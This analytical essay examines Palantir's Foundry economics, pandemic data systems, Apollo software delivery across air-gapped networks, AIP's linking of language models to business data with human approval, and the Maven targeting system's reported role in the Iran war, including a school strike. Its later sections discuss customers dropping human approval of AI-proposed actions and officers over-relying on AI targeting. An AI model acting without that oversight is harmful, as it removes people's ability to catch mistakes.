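Palantir offered its own figures as evidence that Foundry had changed the business. It said that in the second quarter of 2020 a new customer could start working with its data after an average of 14 days, less than a fifth of the time a year earlier, which implies more than 70 days in 2019. But this measures only the time until a customer can begin, which may be long before anyone learns something useful. Another comparison is worse, because it sets the fastest case of one year against the slowest of another. Palantir said that customers of common business systems could start building applications in "as few as" 4 days, down from "as many as" 45.

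Palantir was still making heavy losses in 2019, with a net loss of $579.6 million on revenue of $742.6 million. Paying staff in shares and options accounted for $242.0 million of that loss. Peng (2020), a data science writer, noted in *Palantir Shows Its Cards* that sales and marketing used up almost all of the gross profit. Peng guessed that much of this "sales" work was really consulting, in which staff worked out what each customer's problem was and how its data was organised.

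Palantir's own breakdown supports the guess. The company ran trials for prospective customers at little or no charge. In 2019 the customers in these trials paid $0.6 million and cost Palantir $65.4 million more than that. The same customers paid $18.8 million in the first half of 2020, so the trials were partly an investment.

Contribution margin is a better measure than gross margin of whether Palantir had become a software company. *Reflections on Palantir* argues that it had, citing a gross margin of 80 percent in 2023, against 32 percent for the consultancy Accenture. But because gross margin leaves out sales costs, Palantir's was already 72 percent in 2018. Its contribution margin, which includes sales costs but not pay in shares, rose from 21 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2020. Palantir credited faster installation and fewer engineers per customer. Its engineers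 also stopped flying to customers that spring, which probably helped, but savings on air fares alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

### Airbus and Skywise

Palantir cites Airbus more often than any other customer. Airbus's A350 airliner has five million parts, and hundreds of teams in four countries build it. Airbus adopted Foundry in 2016, when it was trying to produce the plane faster. Palantir's engineers put work orders, missing parts and quality problems into one application, where a team could see what others were doing and search for how someone had fixed a similar defect.

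Palantir says that Airbus used Foundry to raise A350 production by 33 percent. The former engineer, who spent a year in the Toulouse factory, says the software helped to quadruple the pace. Neither gives a starting date or a baseline, so the two figures may describe different periods. Neither separates the software's effect from everything else Airbus was doing, and output of a new aircraft normally rises as workers gain practice and suppliers catch up. The application plausibly saved people time, but the 33 percent increase was a result of the whole programme.

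In 2017 Airbus and Palantir extended the arrangement to airlines through Skywise, a shared platform for flight, engineering and maintenance data. By 2020 it connected more than 100 airlines and 9,000 aircraft. It is hard to tell from these numbers what the airlines gained. Palantir called each airline "an existing or potential customer", but it had only 125 paying customers across 36 industries that year, so many of the airlines can't have been paying it directly.

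### The pandemic systems

Foundry's most public test was the COVID-19 pandemic, when health agencies needed to combine data from many organisations within weeks. Palantir could offer them a ready-made disease-tracking ontology to start from. Some agencies allocated protective equipment using features first written for oil production.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) used Foundry for its COVID-19 Data Store, which brought together figures on hospital capacity and the spread of the disease. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used it for HHS Protect, which did a similar job nationally. In July 2020, with only a few days' notice, HHS told hospitals to stop sending daily figures to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and to report through the new HHS arrangement instead. The confusion that followed came largely from the change in reporting, so it is poor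 evidence of how well Foundry worked, as are the figures hospitals managed to report.

Tiberius, a related system, helped federal officials quickly divide vaccine doses among the states, but its allocations depended on the supply totals they gave it. In December 2020 many states learned they would get fewer doses than expected. General Gustave Perna, who was in charge of distribution, apologised and explained that the forecasts had included doses not yet ready for release.

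Measuring what Foundry added would require a comparison, such as one between similar regions with and without it. National emergency systems leave little room for this. The number of datasets joined or doses allocated measures activity, and the number of lives saved depends far more on vaccines, staff and policy than on the software.

### Dependence and public trust

The NHS paid Palantir £1 for its first pandemic contract. In December 2020 it signed a two-year deal worth about £23 million, and in 2023 it chose a group led by Palantir for a national data platform worth up to £330 million over seven years. Palantir's registration statement describes the general method of starting with a cheap trial and then expanding. When a public body begins this way, its staff may learn the software and build their work around it before anyone compares the alternatives.

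Palantir says that it connects a customer's existing systems without replacing them, and that outside programs can use the data. Its contracts generally let customers leave early. Some did, and News Corp moved its work to an internal team, as it had planned.

The more a customer builds inside Foundry, the harder it is to leave. Its raw data may still be in the original systems, but the customer would have to rebuild the ontology, permissions, calculations and applications somewhere else. One financial customer went from a single use to more than 70 streams of work. Palantir presents such growth as a benefit because new applications can reuse earlier ones, but it also raises the cost of switching. Palantir's move from labour to product also makes leaving harder, because a Foundry customer rents the platform. Customers who pay for custom software often own the intellectual property, as Palantir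 observed in a passage of its registration statement that Peng quotes.

Palantir has come to depend less on its largest customers, so losing one hospital system would now hurt it much less than it would hurt the hospitals. The top 20 customers supplied 67 percent of revenue in 2019. Computer Weekly reports that they paid an average of $64.6 million each in 2024, which together works out at about 45 percent of that year's $2.9 billion revenue. In 2025 revenue reached $4.5 billion from 954 customers, 54 percent of it from governments.

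Trust is a separate problem, because patients don't choose the NHS's supplier. The campaigning news site openDemocracy sued over the December 2020 contract, and in 2021 the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond the pandemic. Much of the hostility to Palantir concerns its other customers. In 2025 Mathews noted protests over the company's work for US immigration enforcement and its partnership with the Israeli military.

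Palantir responds that institutions with sensitive records choose it because it takes privacy seriously. But access controls don't address objections to the company itself, and if patients withhold information because of those objections, Foundry can't recover the missing data.

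## Apollo's delivery of software, and what AIP reused

Most companies that sell software over the internet run one main copy of it, so a single fix reaches every customer. Palantir couldn't do this because many of its customers would not put their data in a shared cloud, and some were not allowed to. An intelligence agency might run Gotham on an air-gapped network, which has no physical connection to the internet, and a manufacturer might run Foundry in its own data centre. Palantir had to update each installation separately.

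By 2022 there were hundreds of installations of Palantir's software. Each ran many programs, called services, such as one for search and another for maps. Services depend on one another, so a new version of one may fail when it runs with an old version of another. Customers also have their own rules about changes. A hospital might allow upgrades only at night, and a classified site might require an official to approve each one. Palantir wrote Apollo to keep track of these dependencies and rules and carry out the upgrades.

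### From internal tool to product

When Palantir filed to list its shares in August 2020, it described Gotham and Foundry as its two principal platforms. It told investors that it could deliver software to disconnected networks at effectively the same rate as to the cloud, so it could hope to have costs similar to a cloud company's even when serving customers who would never share a cloud.

Palantir's annual report for 2020, *Form 10-K*, still listed two principal platforms but described Apollo separately as a "continuous delivery and product infrastructure platform". Continuous delivery means releasing software in frequent, largely automated updates. At a demonstration day in April 2022, Palantir offered Apollo to other software companies and to firms with their own engineering teams. That November, Palantir (2022) announced that it would work with the defence contractor Lockheed Martin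 to deliver software for the US Navy's combat systems. By 2026 the company listed Apollo as one of four platforms, along with Gotham, Foundry and AIP.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a team at Palantir fixes a bug in a map service and numbers the new version 5.2. The team's build tools turn the code into an installable package and store it. They also send Apollo a manifest, a short description of what the release needs, which in this case is version 3.0 or later of the search service.

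Many companies would now push the release through a fixed series of sites. The developers would have to know the rules of every site, which becomes hard to manage with hundreds of them. Palantir's *Introduction* to Apollo describes a "pull" model instead. Developers set the tests that a release must pass to move from one release channel to the next, for example from "canary", for early trials, to "stable". The people who run each installation choose a channel and say when changes may happen. Four invented installations show how these rules combine:

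| Installation | Channel | Search version | Changes allowed | What happens to map 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir test site | Canary | 3.1 | Any time | Apollo installs it at once |
| Food maker | Stable | 3.1 | Sundays, 2 to 4 a.m. | Waits for promotion to stable, then for Sunday |
| Hospital group | Stable | 2.8 | Any night | Waits for promotion and a newer search service |
| Classified site | Stable | 3.1 | After approval | Waits for promotion, delivery across the air gap and approval |

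According to Palantir's white paper on Apollo (2025), a small control program at each installation reports which versions are running there. A central hub compares the report with what the installation should be running and draws up a plan for any difference. Once every condition is met, the hub sends the plan to the local program to carry out.

The local program starts the new map service beside the old one and gradually moves users across, while Apollo monitors it for errors and slow responses. If the new version seems faulty, Apollo or an engineer can recall it. After that, no other installation will receive it, and those already running it usually move to a version known to work. But if 5.2 has changed how the service stores its data, 5.1 may not be able to read the data, in which case the installation has to wait for 5.3.

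These checks catch software that crashes or slows down. They would probably miss a release that ran quickly and without error messages but drew every village ten kilometres too far north.

When a stable release has not reached an installation for more than five days, Apollo marks it "stale" and shows whom to contact. Somebody then has to persuade the hospital group to upgrade its search service, or ask a customer to lift a ban on changes.

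### Crossing an air gap

The classified site needs its own hub because the central one can't reach it. Palantir's *Export and Import* describes how the two work together. On a schedule or on request, the outer hub compresses the releases the site needs into one package, called a bundle. The bundle includes only the parts needed for the upgrade, and the inner hub uses its existing records to reassemble the full releases.

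A person has to transfer the bundle to the inner hub. At Palantir's own classified installations, according to Palantir (2023), staff at the network operations centre do this, following the security rules for that network. The inner hub can then plan and install the upgrades by itself. If Apollo has no access to the store that holds the packages, the bundle contains only their descriptions, and the customer has to deliver the packages some other way.

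Recall notices also reach a classified site in a bundle. If engineers outside discover a fault in map 5.2 an hour after the courier leaves, the site may install that version and keep it until the next delivery, unless its own monitoring catches the fault first.

A central operations team checks and approves configuration changes in the classified installations. Staff respond to alerts using written instructions, and developers write the repairs. Palantir calls the whole process "autonomous deployment", which fits the planning and installation but not the work people do. Palantir included air-gapped management among the features it presented in April 2022, but did not open the export and import tools to all Apollo hubs until June 2026, according to its *What's new* (2026).

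### What the upgrade counts measure

Palantir reported an average of 20,000 upgrades a week in the second quarter of 2019 and more than 41,000 a year later. Palantir's *Apollo Overview* (2023) reported more than 90,000 deployments a week. According to the 2025 white paper, Apollo upgraded more than 70,000 "entities" a day, or about 490,000 a week. An entity may not be the same thing as an upgrade or a deployment, so the four figures don't form a reliable trend.

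The number of installations also grew. Palantir reported more than 250 customer environments in 2022 and, in its press release for the demonstration day, more than 300 environments in all. The difference may be its own test sites. By 2025 Palantir claimed more than 700.

According to the 2023 data sheet, Apollo managed well over 100,000 services, apparently counting each installed copy. The 90,000 weekly deployments therefore averaged less than one per copy.

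The high count shows that Palantir had automated a lot of work, since no team could make 90,000 changes a week by hand. But it is a poor measure of reliability, because developers can raise it by splitting one release into five, and repairing a bad release raises it again. The same data sheet gives a change failure rate (the share of changes that made a service worse) of 4.5 percent. If that rate applied to all 90,000 weekly deployments, about 4,000 of them caused problems.

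That isn't necessarily a bad record, since the industry benchmark Palantir used puts anything up to 15 percent in its top class, and Palantir reported restoring service in an average of 4.9 minutes. But these results come from Palantir's own testing between 2017 and 2022. The data sheet also says a finished change takes an average of 3.5 minutes to reach a running system, which almost certainly doesn't include the time needed to carry a bundle into a classified building.

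Palantir's response to Log4j is better evidence. In December 2021 security researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging component that a huge number of programs used. Palantir says it used Apollo to fix its own and its customers' software in more than 200 environments, some on classified networks, within hours. This is also the company's account, but it describes how long one urgent job took across many sites, which matters more to a customer than the number of upgrades in a week.

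### Permission to hold classified data

The American military wants evidence about how a supplier controls its software before trusting it with sensitive data. The Defense Information Systems Agency grades cloud services by Impact Level, currently 2, 4, 5 or 6. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information, including some held in national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

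Palantir's cloud service received a provisional authorisation at Level 6 in October 2022. "Provisional" means that each agency still has to authorise its own use, but it can rely on the evidence already gathered. Apollo supplied some of that evidence, such as scans of releases for known security flaws and records of who approved each change and when.

In February 2026 the agency extended the Level 5 and 6 authorisations to customers' own data centres and to the edge, meaning computers near the work, such as a server in the back of a vehicle. The extension covers all four platforms on hardware the customer chooses. Palantir expects that customers will not have to repeat the software's security assessment at every site.

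Impact Levels are about protecting data, and a system can meet them while holding poor data.

### A request in AIP

Palantir launched AIP in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A large language model can write a plausible purchase order, but by itself it can't access a company's inventory data or send the order to a supplier. AIP connects the model to the same ontology people use in Gotham and Foundry.

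Palantir's *The Ontology system* uses an imaginary medical equipment maker to explain the permissions. Suppose an analyst there asks AIP why a batch of pumps will be late and what the company can do. The software gives the language model the work orders and shipments that the analyst may see, but leaves out a restricted column of prices. The model then calls a function, a program that does a defined calculation, to forecast when each of two suppliers could deliver the missing valves.

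The second supplier is faster, so the model proposes the action of ordering 400 valves from it. The analyst has permission to run forecasts but not to buy anything, so a purchasing manager reviews and approves the proposal. Writeback creates the order in the company's purchasing system, and a log records what happened.

| Step | Already in the older platforms | New with AIP |
|---|---|---|
| Find the permitted objects | Ontology and access restrictions (Gotham); data pipelines (Foundry) | A language model reads them and interprets the question |
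| Run the forecast | Functions and managed models (Foundry) | The language model chooses the function and its inputs |
| Propose the order | Predefined actions (Foundry) | The language model drafts the action |
| Approve it | Permissions on actions (Foundry); leaving decisions to people (Gotham) | The manager reviews a machine's proposal |
| Write it back | Writeback (Foundry) | Nothing essential |
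| Log it | Audit trail (Gotham) | The log also covers AI agents |
| Keep the software current | Automated delivery (Apollo) | Apollo has another platform to deliver |

The table compares what the features do, but Palantir may have rewritten much of the code behind them. Machine suggestions were not entirely new, since Gotham's Ava already made them. The language model added the ability to take a request in ordinary words and put together a response from tools that programmers had built for other purposes.

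The manager's approval is the step a customer is most likely to drop. Palantir describes a "journey from augmentation to automation", and a company that approves hundreds of similar orders a day will be tempted to let the software place them without approval.

### Did the older platforms make AIP possible?

Palantir now presents the ontology as a system in which people and AI agents work together. Readers have reason to be suspicious of this claim, because Palantir's engineers designed the ontology for human analysts, and the company has an interest in telling customers that they need its older products to use AIP.

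The dates support Palantir on the main point, though. Writeback, functions and actions were all in its documents by 2021, and it had its Level 6 authorisation six months before AIP appeared. All of this predates ChatGPT, which helps to explain how Palantir could offer a language model that acts on live business data so soon afterwards.

The older platforms gave Palantir a head start on AIP, mostly with customers who had already done the slow work of mapping their data and setting permissions. A new customer still has to do that work. The platforms weren't strictly necessary for this kind of product, since any programmer can connect a language model to a database and a few functions without buying an ontology.

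Sales figures don't show how much the ontology itself contributes. Palantir credited AIP for the 121 percent growth in its American commercial revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but customers may have been buying the language model, the engineers' help or the company's reputation. A better test would be to give the same model the same tasks with and without the ontology, then compare the errors and the cost of setting it up.

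### What permission checks can't catch

Permissions can stop the language model from reading the price column or placing an order without authority, but they don't ensure that the shipment records are right. If a warehouse forgot to record a delivery of valves, the model will recommend buying valves the company already has, and every check will pass. A false merge in Gotham would cause the same problem, because the model could write a confident paragraph about Anna Doe's contacts based on a phone call wrongly attributed to her.

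The recommendation may also be flawed even when the data are good. The forecast might leave out the second supplier's record of faulty valves, or the model might call the wrong function. The manager could catch either mistake by checking the sources and the calculation, but AIP is meant to save people that work.

Customers can also set permissions badly. According to *The Ontology system*, an AI agent may take its access from the person using it or from a project. If the project has wider access than the person, the customer has to make sure the agent's answers don't reveal anything the person couldn't open directly.

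### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon's Maven programme began before AIP and continued after it. The programme started in 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning, and Palantir joined after Google withdrew in response to staff protests. Palantir's part, the Maven Smart System, did work much like Gotham's. It put the detections on a map with other intelligence so that officers could examine possible targets and pass them on.

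Maven began using language models later. The Next Web (June 2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* that Maven was running Claude, Anthropic's language model, during the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status in the budget. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

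One strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 120 children. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven. Developpez.com summarised that report in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, but the headline overstates the role of Palantir's AI by calling it the origin of the strike. The summary itself lists Maven as one of several contributing factors. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

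Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir replied there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

Palantir and the investigators could both be right, since Palantir was describing its software and the investigators how people used it. Maven may have worked as designed when it showed an old image to an authorized officer, who then trusted it too much. That would not entirely clear Palantir, because a designer can display an image's age in large type or block a target until someone has obtained a newer image. To judge Palantir's share of the blame, outsiders would need to know which image the officers saw, whether its date was visible, what Maven recommended and how long anyone spent checking.

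The broader claim that Maven makes strikes safer for civilians also has little support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, but more strikes or looser rules could also explain the rise, and the Somali experiments came well before the version of Maven used in Iran. By November 2026, Palantir was making civilian protection a focus of its case for military targeting software, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).
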